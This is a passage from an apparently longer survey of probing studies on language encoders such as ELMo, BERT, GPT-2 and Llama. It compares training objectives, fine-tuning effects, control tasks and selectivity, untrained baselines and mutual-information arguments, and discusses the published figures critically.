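Even an encoder with random weights reaches 54.42, so a good part of every score comes from training the probes. The untrained encoder's layer 0 gives different words different vectors, so a probe can learn which labels go with which words. The random recurrent layers mostly scramble this information. A probe on either of them alone averages about 39, compared with 52.14 on layer 0.

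GloVe ignores context, yet its average of 60.55 is higher than those of the encoders trained on conjuncts or semantic dependency links. However, GloVe was trained on far more text than the treebank contains.

The amount of training text matters far more than the choice among the better objectives. Language modelling leads supertagging by only 0.43 points. But the first recurrent layer of the public ELMo, which was trained on language modelling with 800 million words, averages 79.05, over 12 points more than language modelling on the treebank. No treebank is nearly that large, so the main practical advantage of language modelling is that it needs no labels.

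### Closely related tasks

For a particular target, training on a closely related task often works better than language modelling. For each target, the next table compares the language model trained on the treebank with the best of the eleven supervised encoders, again with a scalar mix.

| Target | Language modelling | Best supervised encoder | Public ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, Web Treebank | 86.76 | 90.75 (parts of speech) | 95.09 |
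| Dependency links, Web Treebank | 86.42 | 91.66 (dependency links) | 86.56 |
| Dependency labels, Web Treebank | 85.93 | 90.98 (dependency labels) | 91.69 |
| Semantic tags | 90.11 | 91.21 (supertags) | 93.86 |
| Prepositions, own meaning | 67.32 | 65.57 (supertags) | 84.65 |
| Prepositions, role marked | 50.44 | 50.07 (supertags) | 74.56 |
| Named entities | 58.50 | 53.51 (parts of speech) | 82.90 |
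| Grammatical errors | 1.29 | 4.52 (supertags) | 27.54 |
| Coreference | 71.62 | 71.96 (conjuncts) | 73.24 |

On six of the nine targets, at least one supervised encoder beats the language model, but no single supervised encoder does well on all of them. GloVe scores 72.96 on coreference, higher than every encoder trained on the treebank, which fits the earlier evidence that these probes rely mostly on word identity.

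An encoder trained to predict dependency links on a million words of news scores five points higher at that task on web text than the public ELMo. ELMo was trained on 800 times as much text, but without dependency labels.

Training on one task can help with a different one. On dependency labels, the encoders trained on supertags (88.11), semantic dependency labels (87.75), parts of speech (87.72) and chunks (87.57) also beat language modelling. Liu and colleagues add dependency links to this list, but in their results that encoder scored 84.18, below language modelling. Learning whether two words are linked apparently did little to help the encoder represent the type of link.

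### The scores for layer 0

In the language model trained on the treebank, layer 0 averages 66.53, slightly higher than the two recurrent layers (65.91 and 65.82) and the best of any single layer in the encoders trained on the treebank. Layer 0 is supposed to contain no context, so Liu and colleagues suggest that a language model's ability to generalise comes at first from information about individual words. This is plausible because a million words contain plenty of examples of a suffix like "-ing" but far fewer of any particular pattern linking distant words. The character layer could therefore learn something useful before the recurrent layers do.

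The detailed scores make it doubtful that the small language model's layer 0 vectors are free of context. Prepositions are the clearest test, because spelling doesn't help distinguish one use of "with" from another. On the meaning that a preposition itself contributes, layer 0 of the small language model scores 67.32, compared with 51.54 for GloVe and 52.41 for layer 0 of the public ELMo.

On semantic tags it scores 90.22. The most-frequent-tag baseline scores between 82 and 85, and layer 0 of the public ELMo scores 83.99. It is hard to see how a layer without context could do so much better after training on so much less text. The figures may come from vectors that did include context, or the published row may contain another error. The explanation based on individual words needs a new experiment before anyone relies on it.

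### Weaknesses of the comparison

Language modelling's first place depends on the named-entity target, where it leads supertagging by more than nine points. Without that target, supertagging would average 68.19 and language modelling 67.49. Other targets favour the supervised encoders, since three of the nine repeat a training task on different text.

The scores for grammatical errors are also erratic. A probe on layer 2 of the supertagging encoder scores 25.15, while the probe with a scalar mix scores 4.52, even though the mix could put nearly all its weight on layer 2. If the mix had matched layer 2 on this one target, supertagging's average would have risen to about 68.4, well ahead of language modelling. Liu and colleagues give a single figure for each encoder and don't estimate how much it would change if they retrained the encoder.

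The small corpus probably hurts language modelling more than the other objectives. A language model must choose among thousands of words, many of which occur only a few times in the treebank, while a part-of-speech tagger chooses among about 50 labels that are mostly common. The ranking of the objectives might therefore be different with ten million words. It might also be different for transformers. Liu and colleagues left out BERT and the OpenAI model because the code for pretraining them was not public.

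With equal amounts of text, language modelling is about as good as the best supervised tasks, and the experiment can't show that it is better.

### Probing after fine-tuning

People often fine-tune an encoder instead of freezing it. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) tested whether the linguistic information that probes find in BERT survives fine-tuning. They fine-tuned BERT (base) on MNLI (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), SQuAD (question answering) and dependency parsing. They then froze each fine-tuned model and trained new edge probes on it. The table gives the original F1 score and the change after fine-tuning.

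| Probing task | Original BERT | After MNLI | After SQuAD | After parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 97.53 | −0.17 | −1.52 | −0.22 |
| Phrase types | 84.35 | −2.18 | +0.08 | +4.35 |
| Dependency labels | 95.45 | −0.51 | −2.49 | +0.18 |
| Semantic roles | 92.87 | −0.36 | −2.90 | −0.50 |
| Coreference | 95.72 | −0.49 | −0.84 | −1.22 |

Most of the changes are small, and many could be noise, since scores vary by about 0.5 points between probing runs and 0.7 between fine-tuning runs. The drops of two to three points after fine-tuning on SQuAD are larger than that, but far smaller than the 13.61 points that part-of-speech probes lose on a BERT with random weights. Merchant and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning does not make BERT forget linguistic structure.

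Edge-probing scores may remain stable after fine-tuning partly because fine-tuning changes some layers more than others. Merchant and colleagues compared the geometry of the vectors before and after fine-tuning and found that MNLI and SQuAD mainly affect the top layers. Edge probes can draw on more than one layer, so they may be recovering the same information from layers that hardly changed. The vectors also changed more on text from the fine-tuning task than on Wikipedia sentences. The probing datasets are not drawn from MNLI or SQuAD, so they may understate how much the vectors change on the fine-tuning task's own text.

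Fine-tuning can also rearrange information without removing it. In *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing*, Zhao, Dufter and colleagues (2020) trained MLP probes to identify a word's semantic class in context, such as whether "Apple" is an organisation or a food. They used one yes-or-no probe for each of 34 classes. On layer 11 of the original BERT (base), the probes reached an F1 of 0.835.

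Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT on part-of-speech tagging and applied the same probes to the new vectors. The score fell to 0.072, but it recovered to 0.735 when they trained new probes on the fine-tuned vectors. Most of the information was still there, but the original probes could no longer extract it. The remaining drop of 0.1 may be a real loss of information. Zhao and colleagues suggest that syntactic information displaces some semantic information in the upper layers.

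Fine-tuning on sentiment or paraphrase detection changed the vectors much less. In those tasks, the classifier uses only the vector of a special symbol at the start of the input, while tagging trains the vectors of all the words. After fine-tuning on paraphrase detection, retrained probes did slightly better than on the original BERT.

These results mean that if a probe used for monitoring stops working after the model is updated, that is not evidence that the model has lost the property the probe was trained to detect. Researchers have to train a new probe to find out.

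### Fine-tuning on an intermediate task

People sometimes fine-tune an encoder twice, first on an intermediate task with plenty of labelled data and then on the target task. In *Intermediate-Task Transfer Learning with Pretrained Models for Natural Language Understanding*, Pruksachatkun, Phang and colleagues (2020) tested 11 intermediate tasks and 10 target tasks with RoBERTa (large). The target tasks were mostly tests of reading comprehension, inference and common sense. RoBERTa averaged 78.2 on the target tasks without an intermediate task.

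The best intermediate task was Cosmos QA, a set of questions about the causes and effects of events in blog posts, which raised the average score by 2.6 points. The worst was CCG supertagging, which lowered it by 9.9 points. Supertagging lowered scores by 20.7 points on COPA, where the model picks the more plausible cause or effect of an event, and by 18.2 points on RTE, an inference test. The smallest drop was 1.1 points, on a test of whether a word has the same sense in two sentences.

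This is nearly the opposite of Liu and colleagues' finding that supertagging was among the most useful training tasks. Liu and colleagues started from random weights, so their encoder had nothing to forget, and they tested it on labelling words and pairs of words. Pruksachatkun and colleagues started from RoBERTa, which had already learned a great deal from raw text, and they suspect that intermediate training made it forget some of this. Whether supertagging is a good training task therefore depends on what the encoder has already learned and which task it is used for next.

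Pruksachatkun and colleagues also tested each model on 25 probing tasks to see which skills explained the gains. Unlike most probing studies, they fine-tuned the whole network on these tasks. Training on supertagging left the part-of-speech score unchanged at 98.1, even though it greatly reduced performance on the target tasks. A high part-of-speech score therefore does not guarantee that the model has kept its other knowledge.

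One of their results shows how fine-tuned probing tasks can mislead. After intermediate training on detecting duplicate questions, the part-of-speech score fell by 97.4 points, to almost zero. Training probably failed altogether. Forgetting is an unlikely explanation, because a working network could relearn parts of speech from the labels.

Across all the models, scores on the target tasks correlated strongly with higher-level skills such as coreference. Simple properties, such as sentence length or the tense of the main verb, correlated less strongly. The correlations were not detailed enough to show which skills help with which target tasks.

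### Further training of current models

Large language models are usually trained further after pretraining, and this can also change probing results. Iyer and Shani (2026), in *Every Part Has Its Role*, continued training Llama-3-8B on scientific abstracts, news and YouTube comments. In some versions, they added copies of sentences with certain words replaced by synonyms or more general terms. For example, "The tired coach ran home" could become "The tired trainer ran home". For the controls, they repeated the original sentences instead. Training used only next-word prediction in both cases, so the results don't cover instruction tuning.

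They trained linear probes at nine depths to tell nouns, verbs and adjectives apart. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the original Llama model.

| Layer | Replacements from a dictionary | Replacements chosen in context | Original sentences only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.08 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| 12 | +1.23 | +1.12 | +1.23 |
| 16 | +0.32 | +0.31 | +0.33 |
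| 24 | +1.03 | +0.93 | +1.01 |
| 32 | +1.76 | +1.46 | +1.52 |

Parts of speech became slightly easier to extract from the later layers after any further training. Nearly all of this gain also appears in the control versions, which were trained again on only the original sentences, so the replacements account for little of it.

The evidence on instruction tuning is less direct. In the Holmes benchmark, its effect on probe scores varies widely between models. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) reports that instruction tuning consistently lowers accuracy at recognising grammatical sentences by their probability. The tuned models may still have the grammatical information that this method fails to read out, as with the old probes that Zhao and colleagues applied to a fine-tuned BERT. A model tuned for dialogue may give a low probability to any sentence that appears without context, and asking the larger models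 directly whether a sentence is grammatical can work better.

*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) supports this view with a different method. It identifies the parts of a model that handle subject-verb agreement and compares them across languages. In five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, these parts were about as similar across languages after tuning as before. The comparison does not measure how well each model handles agreement, so it is only limited evidence that grammatical knowledge survives tuning.

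### Probe scores as predictions of fine-tuning results

If probe scores ranked encoders in the same order as fine-tuning results, researchers could choose an encoder with little compute, without updating its weights. Few studies compare the two rankings directly, and the available evidence gives several reasons to doubt that they match.

Even among the early encoders, a higher probing score did not always mean better performance on other tasks. ELMo beats the OpenAI transformer by more than six points in Liu and colleagues' probing average. But on GLUE, a collection of mostly sentence-level tasks, Devlin and colleagues list an average of 75.1 for the fine-tuned OpenAI transformer and 71.0 for a system built on ELMo. The comparison is imperfect because the ELMo system adds its own network on top of the vectors. Still, the OpenAI model cannot see later words, which hurts it badly when a probe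 has to label each word, and much less when a classifier uses the last position, where the model has seen the whole sentence.

The ranking also depends on the probing task. BERT (large) has the highest average of the six encoders but comes fifth on Penn Treebank parts of speech. Part-of-speech scores are too close together to separate good encoders. In a regression on 1,577 accuracy scores, Graichen and colleagues found that scores were significantly higher for parts of speech and other lexical properties, while they were lower for argument structure and hierarchical structure. Harder tasks leave more room for differences between encoders, though those differences may not be relevant to a given application.

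Fine-tuning may still need to change an encoder substantially when its probe score is high. Probes recover dependency labels from the original BERT with an F1 of 95.45, yet of the three tasks that Merchant and colleagues tested, parsing changed BERT the most, starting at layers 4 and 5. Parsing performance also fell the most when they froze the lower layers, whereas for MNLI they could freeze most of the network with little loss. A parser has to find the links between words as well as label them, which evidently requires deeper changes.

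More recent studies support the same conclusion. In Iyer and Shani's experiment, replacing nouns, verbs and adjectives together gave the largest gain in probe accuracy over the control versions, up to 0.45 points at the last layer. Replacing only verbs hardly raised probe accuracy, but in six of eight settings it gave the best average results on seven classification tasks. Differences of less than half a point may be noise, and three broad word classes are a coarse test. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) found across 32 models that syntactic probe results do not predict scores on targeted grammar tests, although those tests do not involve fine-tuning.

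The best recent evidence for probes concerns facts within a model. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) takes relations between a subject and an answer, such as a country and its capital, and measures how well a linear probe can read each relation's answers from the pretrained model. It then derives new relations from the old ones through a random one-to-one mapping and fine-tunes the model on them. The fine-tuned model generalised better when the probe could read the original answers well.

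The model's ability to recall the answers also correlated with generalisation, at 0.63 to 0.74, but mostly because well-recalled relations tend to be linearly readable too. When the fine-tuned model made mistakes, its wrong answers matched the probe's top choices more often than the pretrained model's. This suggests that fine-tuning builds on the same structure the probe detects. A probe may therefore help predict what a model will learn easily, if it tests the knowledge the new task needs. This use is narrower than ranking different encoders by their scores on parts of speech or supertags.

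## What the probe learns by itself

A probe trains on hundreds of thousands of labelled words, so its accuracy may come more from that training than from anything the encoder has learned. Even if the encoder's vector only identifies the word, the probe can match the most-frequent-tag baseline, about 92% on the Penn Treebank, by memorising each word's usual tag. If the vector also identifies the neighbouring words, a powerful probe can memorise which tags go with which word combinations and score higher.

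Hewitt and Liang (2019) argued in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a representation loses no information about the sentence, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from it. They introduced control tasks to measure how much a particular probe can memorise.

### A control task on a small vocabulary

A control task uses the same words and the same set of labels as a real task, but assigns the labels at random. Suppose the training text is "Sarah bought herself a book" and the labels are noun, verb and other. The experimenter draws one random label for each word type (each distinct word in the vocabulary).

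| Word type | Real label here | Control label |
|---|---|---|
| Sarah | noun | verb |
| bought | verb | other |
| herself | other | noun |
| a | other | noun |
| book | noun | other |

A word keeps its control label wherever it occurs. In "Sarah wants to book a flight", the real label of "book" changes to verb, but its control label is still "other". The experimenter then trains a new probe of the same kind on the same vectors to predict the control labels. Grammar doesn't help the probe, because "herself" and "a" share a label only by chance, so it has to identify the word behind each vector and memorise that word's label. For the Penn Treebank, Hewitt and Liang drew the control labels from its 45 tags in proportion to the tags' frequency.

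Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

Words that are missing from the training data put a ceiling on control accuracy. In the test sentence "Tom bought a book", "Tom" also has a random control label, but the probe can only guess it. If a share $s$ of the test tokens are known words and a guess is right with probability $c$, the highest accuracy a probe can expect is

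$$s + (1 - s)\,c.$$

Here $s$ is 3/4 and $c$ is 1/3, so the ceiling is 83%. The real task has no such ceiling, since the capital letter and the following verb both suggest that "Tom" is a noun. In the Penn Treebank, about 96% of tokens in held-out text are known words, so the ceiling there is probably 96 or 97%.

A probe that only looked words up would therefore score about 92% on the real tags and 96% on the control labels, for a selectivity of roughly −4. Pure memorisation thus does not necessarily give zero selectivity. Selectivity also rises when the test text has more new words, even if the encoder is the same. In an extreme case, Wang and colleagues trained and tested their probes for word statistics on sets that shared no words or word sequences. The control probes' $R^2$ was below zero, so selectivity was higher than the real probes' scores.

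### Linear and MLP probes on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang trained part-of-speech probes on the first recurrent layer of an ELMo model pretrained on 5.5 billion words. They used about 40,000 Penn Treebank sentences to train the probes.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, with dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| Linear, rank limited to 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
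| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the large MLP are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the MLP also learned nearly all the random control labels that a probe could learn. Its extra 0.1 points on the real task may reflect the power of the probe more than the content of the vectors. The linear probe also memorised enough words to get 71.2% of the control labels right.

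Ten hidden units were enough for the real task, part-of-speech tagging. The MLP has to pass everything it uses about a word through those ten numbers. This lowers its tagging accuracy only a little, presumably because ELMo already places words with the same tag near each other, but it makes thousands of arbitrary pairings of words and tags much harder to store.

Dropout, which sets a random part of the probe's input and hidden values to zero during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, but it made the MLP slightly less selective. Stopping training early had little effect on part-of-speech probes. Besides a smaller hidden layer, a penalty on large weights and a smaller training set also made the MLP more selective, but only at particular settings, which an experimenter has to search for.

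Selectivity measures how much a probe can memorise, but it does not prove that the probe relied on memorised words in the real task. Hewitt and Liang looked for differences in that task by comparing the errors of ten linear and ten MLP probes. The MLPs were better at distinguishing nouns from adjectives before another noun, but they often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, while the treebank labels it singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP detects evidence for "plural" and "proper noun" separately and combines the two itself. If so, the mistaken category comes from the probe rather than from ELMo.

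The case for linear probes is weaker when the task is to find the word that another word depends on. The control task randomly assigns each word type one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. A bilinear probe, which scores a pair of words by multiplying their vectors through a learned matrix, reached 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control. An MLP with one hidden layer reached 92.3% and 93.0%, a selectivity of −0.7. Even after tuning for selectivity, an MLP with two hidden layers remained more accurate than the bilinear probe (92.8% against 91.0%), so the simpler probe seems to miss some syntactic information. Dropout also worked better on this task, raising the bilinear probe's selectivity from 6.6 to 16.7, while the weight penalty that Hewitt and Liang preferred raised it only to 7.9.

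The contrast between linear and MLP probes also appears in newer models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) probed 25 models, from BERT to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, for inflection (such as past tense) and lexemes (such as "walk" for "walked"). The linear probes were on average more selective than the MLPs on both tasks, although the MLPs were more accurate on lexemes. Selectivity for inflection was usually between 40 and 60 points.

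Selectivity was close to zero for lexemes, which Li and Subramani take as evidence that surface correlations explain most of the high accuracy. But "walked" belongs to "walk" in almost any sentence, so the real task is itself mostly a matter of memorising the label for each word form. Selectivity would therefore be low even if a model represented lexemes perfectly.

In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) argue against choosing probes for their simplicity alone. They compared BERT with one-hot vectors, which have one position per word in the vocabulary and encode only the word's identity. When the probe's complexity was tightly limited, probes using one-hot vectors predicted parts of speech best, but it would be absurd to conclude that these vectors encode more grammar than BERT.

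Pimentel and colleagues propose plotting accuracy against complexity and comparing encoders along the whole curve. One of their complexity measures is how well a probe fits training data with shuffled labels. This tests the probe's ability to memorize individual examples, whereas a control task tests its ability to memorize word types. They also criticize part-of-speech tagging as a probing task, because a word's identity determines most tags. On full dependency parsing, the contextual encoders did far better than the others.

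### Accuracy and selectivity by layer

ELMo's first recurrent layer usually gives the best part-of-speech accuracy, but Hewitt and Liang found that the second layer gives higher selectivity. They also tested an untrained bidirectional LSTM that reads ELMo's context-free word vectors.

| Representation | Linear: accuracy | Linear: selectivity | MLP: accuracy | MLP: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
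| Untrained LSTM | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

The linear probe is 0.6 points less accurate on layer 2 than on layer 1, but its selectivity is 5.4 points higher. Selectivity rises because control accuracy falls from 71.2% to 65.2%, which means that words are harder to identify from layer 2. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on layer 1 score higher partly because they can use word identity more easily, and not because layer 1 represents parts of speech better.

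This is a reason to distrust the accuracy ranking, but it doesn't establish the opposite ranking. Selectivity rose only because the control task was harder, and accuracy on real tags fell. The reversal also doesn't appear with the bilinear dependency probe, whose selectivity is 6.7 on layer 1 and 6.2 on layer 2.

The comparison with the untrained LSTM is more persuasive. The probes on ELMo's layer 2 must be using something that the untrained network lacks, because they reach about the same accuracy with less access to word identity. Accuracy alone doesn't show this effect of training, since layer 2 is barely better than random weights with a linear probe and slightly worse with an MLP.

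### Untrained encoders and smaller training sets

An untrained encoder has learned nothing about language, so whatever a probe achieves on it must come from the probe's training and the network's architecture. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) compared untrained LSTMs with a forward and a backward language model trained on 63 million sentences. They trained MLP probes with 1,000 hidden units on 100%, 10% and 1% of the labelled sentences. The table gives the best recurrent layer in each case.

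| | All labels | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Parts of speech** | | | |
| Language models | 96.9 | 96.1 | 94.8 |
| Untrained LSTM | 93.8 | 90.6 | 74.5 |
| Most frequent tag | 89.9 | 88.6 | 81.8 |
| **CCG supertags** | | | |
| Language models | 93.1 | 90.1 | 83.9 |
| Untrained LSTM | 85.4 | 77.0 | 62.0 |
| Most frequent tag | 71.6 | 68.3 | 62.3 |

With all the training labels, the untrained LSTM beats the most-frequent-tag baseline by 13.8 points on supertags, nearly two-thirds of the language models' 21.5-point lead. A researcher who compared the language models only with that baseline would credit all 21.5 points to pretraining. With 1% of the labels, the untrained LSTM no longer beats the baseline, but the language models still do.

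This is probably because random recurrent weights still carry traces of earlier words forward. With enough training examples, a probe can use these traces to memorise which tag goes with which combination of words. With few, most combinations in the test set are new to the probe.

Zhang and Bowman tested this idea by training probes to identify a neighbouring word, such as the word two places before "book", from the vector of "book" alone. All the trained encoders did worse than the untrained ones, so the trained encoders' advantage in tagging can't come from retaining more information about neighbouring words. Hewitt and Liang's results are consistent with this, since their linear probe was most accurate on control labels when it used the untrained LSTM.

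Results from untrained encoders also cast doubt on some explanations of why layers differ. When Zhang and Bowman probed untrained LSTMs for parts of speech, the first layer beat the second by more than three points. A similar ranking in ELMo may therefore partly reflect the LSTM architecture rather than training.

The untrained baseline is harder to beat with some architectures and probes than with others. Merchant and colleagues' probes still scored about 84 on parts of speech with a randomly initialised BERT. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) reports only 47.9% for an MLP probe on a randomly initialised GPT-2. The datasets and probes differ, but a gap this large shows that beating random weights is a much stronger result for some encoders than for others.

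### Word identity in the representation

Hewitt and Liang argued that only the probe can learn a control task, because its labels are random. But the probe also has to identify the word, and the representation determines how easy that is. Li and colleagues showed how much this matters by running a part-of-speech control task on a pretrained and a randomly initialized GPT-2.

Besides linear and MLP probes, they used a learned prompt. They placed 200 vectors before the input and trained them so that GPT-2 would produce the right label as its next token. GPT-2's weights stayed fixed.

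| Probe | Real, pretrained | Control, pretrained | Selectivity | Real, random | Control, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 | 35.76 |
| MLP | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Learned prompt | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 | 7.66 |

The learned prompt has the worst selectivity of these methods. On the random GPT-2, however, it barely beats always guessing the most common label, which scores 12.58% on the real tags and 6.58% on the control task. A method that could learn the task by itself should have done better. The prompt's 74.48% on the control task with the pretrained GPT-2 must therefore depend heavily on that model, which makes words easy to identify.

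The learned prompt is an unusual probe, because its vectors influence GPT-2's computation at every layer instead of taking a finished representation as input. But when Li and colleagues randomised the weights, control accuracy also fell by 13 points for the linear probe and 24 for the MLP probe. Control accuracy therefore depends on both the probe's capacity and the representation. This is a problem when comparing layers or encoders, but much less so when comparing probes on the same vectors, as Hewitt and Liang did with linear and MLP probes.

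The same point explains why selectivity for a word's depth in the syntax tree was negative in the Pythia models that Wang and colleagues probed. Selectivity still rose steadily during training, so its change over time was more informative than its sign.

Selectivity remains a standard check, but it can also be high when words are hard to identify or when many test words are new. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, therefore goes too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property".

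### Labels that do not belong to words

Control tasks suit labels that attach to single words. Names and chunks can span several words, and it isn't obvious whether a name like "Bank of England" should get one random label or one for each word. A topic label applies to a whole article, so it has no word type to attach to. In *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, Aduah and Meyer (2025) therefore used a control task only for parts of speech, and compared their probes for names and news topics with untrained networks.

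Another option is to keep the test words out of the training data. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) does this for probes that count how often a letter occurs in a word. The count is fixed for each word, so a probe could memorise it, but that would not help with words it has never seen. This method works less well for parts of speech, because common words such as "with" and "the" could appear in only one of the two sets, and the test would no longer resemble ordinary text.

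Comparing accuracy on seen and unseen words in a standard test set is also misleading, because the unseen words are mostly rare. *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) proposes sampling the two groups in the same way to make them comparable, and applies this to part-of-speech probes on a translation system.

### Shortcuts in the test sets

Memorisation improves a probe's test score only if the probe can answer some test items by recalling its training data. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, looked for such items in 17 probing datasets. These items made up 97% of the Penn Treebank's part-of-speech test set and about 90% of both the Web Treebank data and the chunking data, but only 3% of a dataset on relations between nouns.

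They describe these as items that have only one label in the training data. That can't be quite right for the Penn Treebank, because the most-frequent-tag baseline labels only about 92% of tokens correctly. The count probably includes words that have several labels in training.

Ray Choudhury and Kalra then removed these items and tested linear probes on the top layers of BERT (base) and a BERT with random weights. The table gives accuracy; the scores on the full test sets are calculated from the percentage drops they list.

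| Task | BERT, full set | BERT, filtered | Random, full set | Random, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, Penn Treebank | 96.8 | 83.3 | 66.0 | 24.8 |
| Parts of speech, Web Treebank | 94.4 | 79.7 | 63.5 | 25.9 |
| Chunking | 92.6 | 81.4 | 67.5 | 50.3 |

Both encoders do worse on the filtered sets, but the random encoder's performance drops far more on parts of speech. This pattern held for 11 of the 17 datasets. The probes on BERT can evidently handle many words they could not have looked up. The filtered Penn Treebank set is small, though, at about 1,600 of 56,700 tokens.

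Ray Choudhury and Kalra conclude that shortcuts in the data largely explain why pretrained and random encoders often score alike. Their part-of-speech results don't test this directly, because the two encoders were already 31 points apart on the full Penn Treebank set. A better test would be to filter the test set on which Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTM came within about three points of the trained models.

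Filtering also failed to separate the encoders on the task of deciding whether one word depends on another in the Penn Treebank. The linear probe scored 64.5 on BERT and 63.1 on the random version. The gap was wider with an MLP, which scored 86.7 and 80.1. The linear probe was probably too weak for this task, so its low score was not evidence that BERT lacked the information.

### Control tasks in African languages

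Aduah and Meyer built a part-of-speech control task for six African languages and applied it to seven multilingual encoders, using MLP probes with 50 hidden units. The table shows the range of selectivity across the encoders at each one's best layer.

| Language | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Igbo | −0.8 | 7.6 |
| Hausa | 9.8 | 26.6 |
| Swahili | 16.4 | 23.6 |
| Naija Pidgin | 14.6 | 27.3 |
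| Luganda | 18.9 | 28.0 |
| isiXhosa | 30.9 | 43.1 |

Aduah and Meyer attribute the low scores for Igbo to the shortage of related languages in the encoders' training text, but their own results make it doubtful that this is the main cause. AfriBERTa scores −0.8 on Igbo, which was in its training data, and 30.9 on isiXhosa, which was not. Vocabulary is a more likely explanation. isiXhosa combines many grammatical elements into long words, so more of its test words are probably new, which lowers the highest possible score on the control task and raises selectivity.

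Comparing encoders within a language is safer, because the test words and their random labels stay the same. AfroXLMR-large, which is XLM-R-large with further training on African languages, was more selective than the original in all six languages. For Luganda, which was in neither encoder's training data, selectivity rose from 20.0 to 27.0.

### Control tasks for chain-of-thought states

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, adapted control tasks to a setting where the obvious shortcut is a word's position. They had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B solve problems step by step, and saved the vector at each word piece of the reasoning. They then inserted each vector into a run in which the same model had to answer immediately. They labelled the vector "recovering" if the model answered correctly and "failed" if it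 didn't.

Linear probes learned to predict this label from the vector. Their average AUROC over 25 tasks was 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random recovering vector above a random failed one, so 0.5 is chance.

Vectors from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often, so a probe could do well just by working out the position. Mehrafarin and Konstas used two controls for this:

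- **One random label per position.** Every vector at, say, position 12 gets the same label, so a probe can succeed only by identifying positions.
- **Real labels shuffled within each position.** Position 12 keeps its true success rate, but which problems succeed there becomes random. A probe can still use the success rate but nothing specific to the problem.

For Llama, the control probes reached 0.62 and 0.55, well below the 0.84 reached with the real labels. With shuffled labels, selectivity was positive in all 50 combinations of task and model, though it was only 0.04 for Qwen on questions about causes.

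Position therefore explains little of the probes' success, but neither control rules out that the probes rely on the word piece itself. Vectors at numbers or at the end of a calculation might recover the answer more often than vectors at "the", and a probe could learn this without detecting anything about the state of the reasoning. Testing for this would require shuffling labels among vectors for the same word piece, which is closer to Hewitt and Liang's original control.

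## Information and ease of extraction

Control tasks measure how much a probe can memorise, but they don't define what it means for a vector to contain a property. Information theory offers an exact definition, but it implies that BERT's vectors contain no more information about parts of speech than the raw text does.

### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If a tag $T$ takes the value $t$ with probability $p(t)$, its entropy is

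$$H(T) = -\sum_t p(t) \log_2 p(t).$$

Suppose a text contains four equally common tokens: "Sarah" as a noun, "book" as a noun, "book" as a verb, and "a" with the tag "other". A random token is a noun with probability 1/2, a verb with probability 1/4 and "other" with probability 1/4. The entropy of the tag is $\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac14 \cdot 2 + \tfrac14 \cdot 2 = 1.5$ bits.

Knowing the word $W$ removes most of this uncertainty. "Sarah" and "a" have only one tag each, while "book" leaves one bit, the choice between noun and verb. Half the tokens are "book", so the average remaining uncertainty, written $H(T \mid W)$, is 0.5 bits. Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty:

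$$I(T;W) = H(T) - H(T \mid W) = 1.5 - 0.5 = 1 \text{ bit}.$$

A vector that also encoded whether the previous word was "a" or "to" would determine the tag of "book", so it would contain all 1.5 bits.

### The argument from mutual information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, use this definition to question whether probing can reveal anything about an encoder. Their argument has three steps:

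1. Asking how much a representation $R$ captures about a tag means asking for the mutual information $I(T;R)$.
2. The encoder computes $R$ from the sentence $S$ alone, and processing cannot add information. Therefore $I(T;R) \le I(T;S)$, a result known as the data-processing inequality.
3. No two words in context get exactly the same vector. In principle, each vector therefore identifies the sentence and position it came from, so the encoder loses nothing and $I(T;R) = I(T;S)$.

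If this is right, every encoder that keeps its inputs distinct, even one with random weights, has the same amount of information about the tags. The amount depends only on how fully English sentences determine the tags of their words.

The argument also favours powerful probes. A probe $q$ has an average loss of

$$-\mathbb{E}\,\log_2 q(t \mid r) = H(T \mid R) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q),$$

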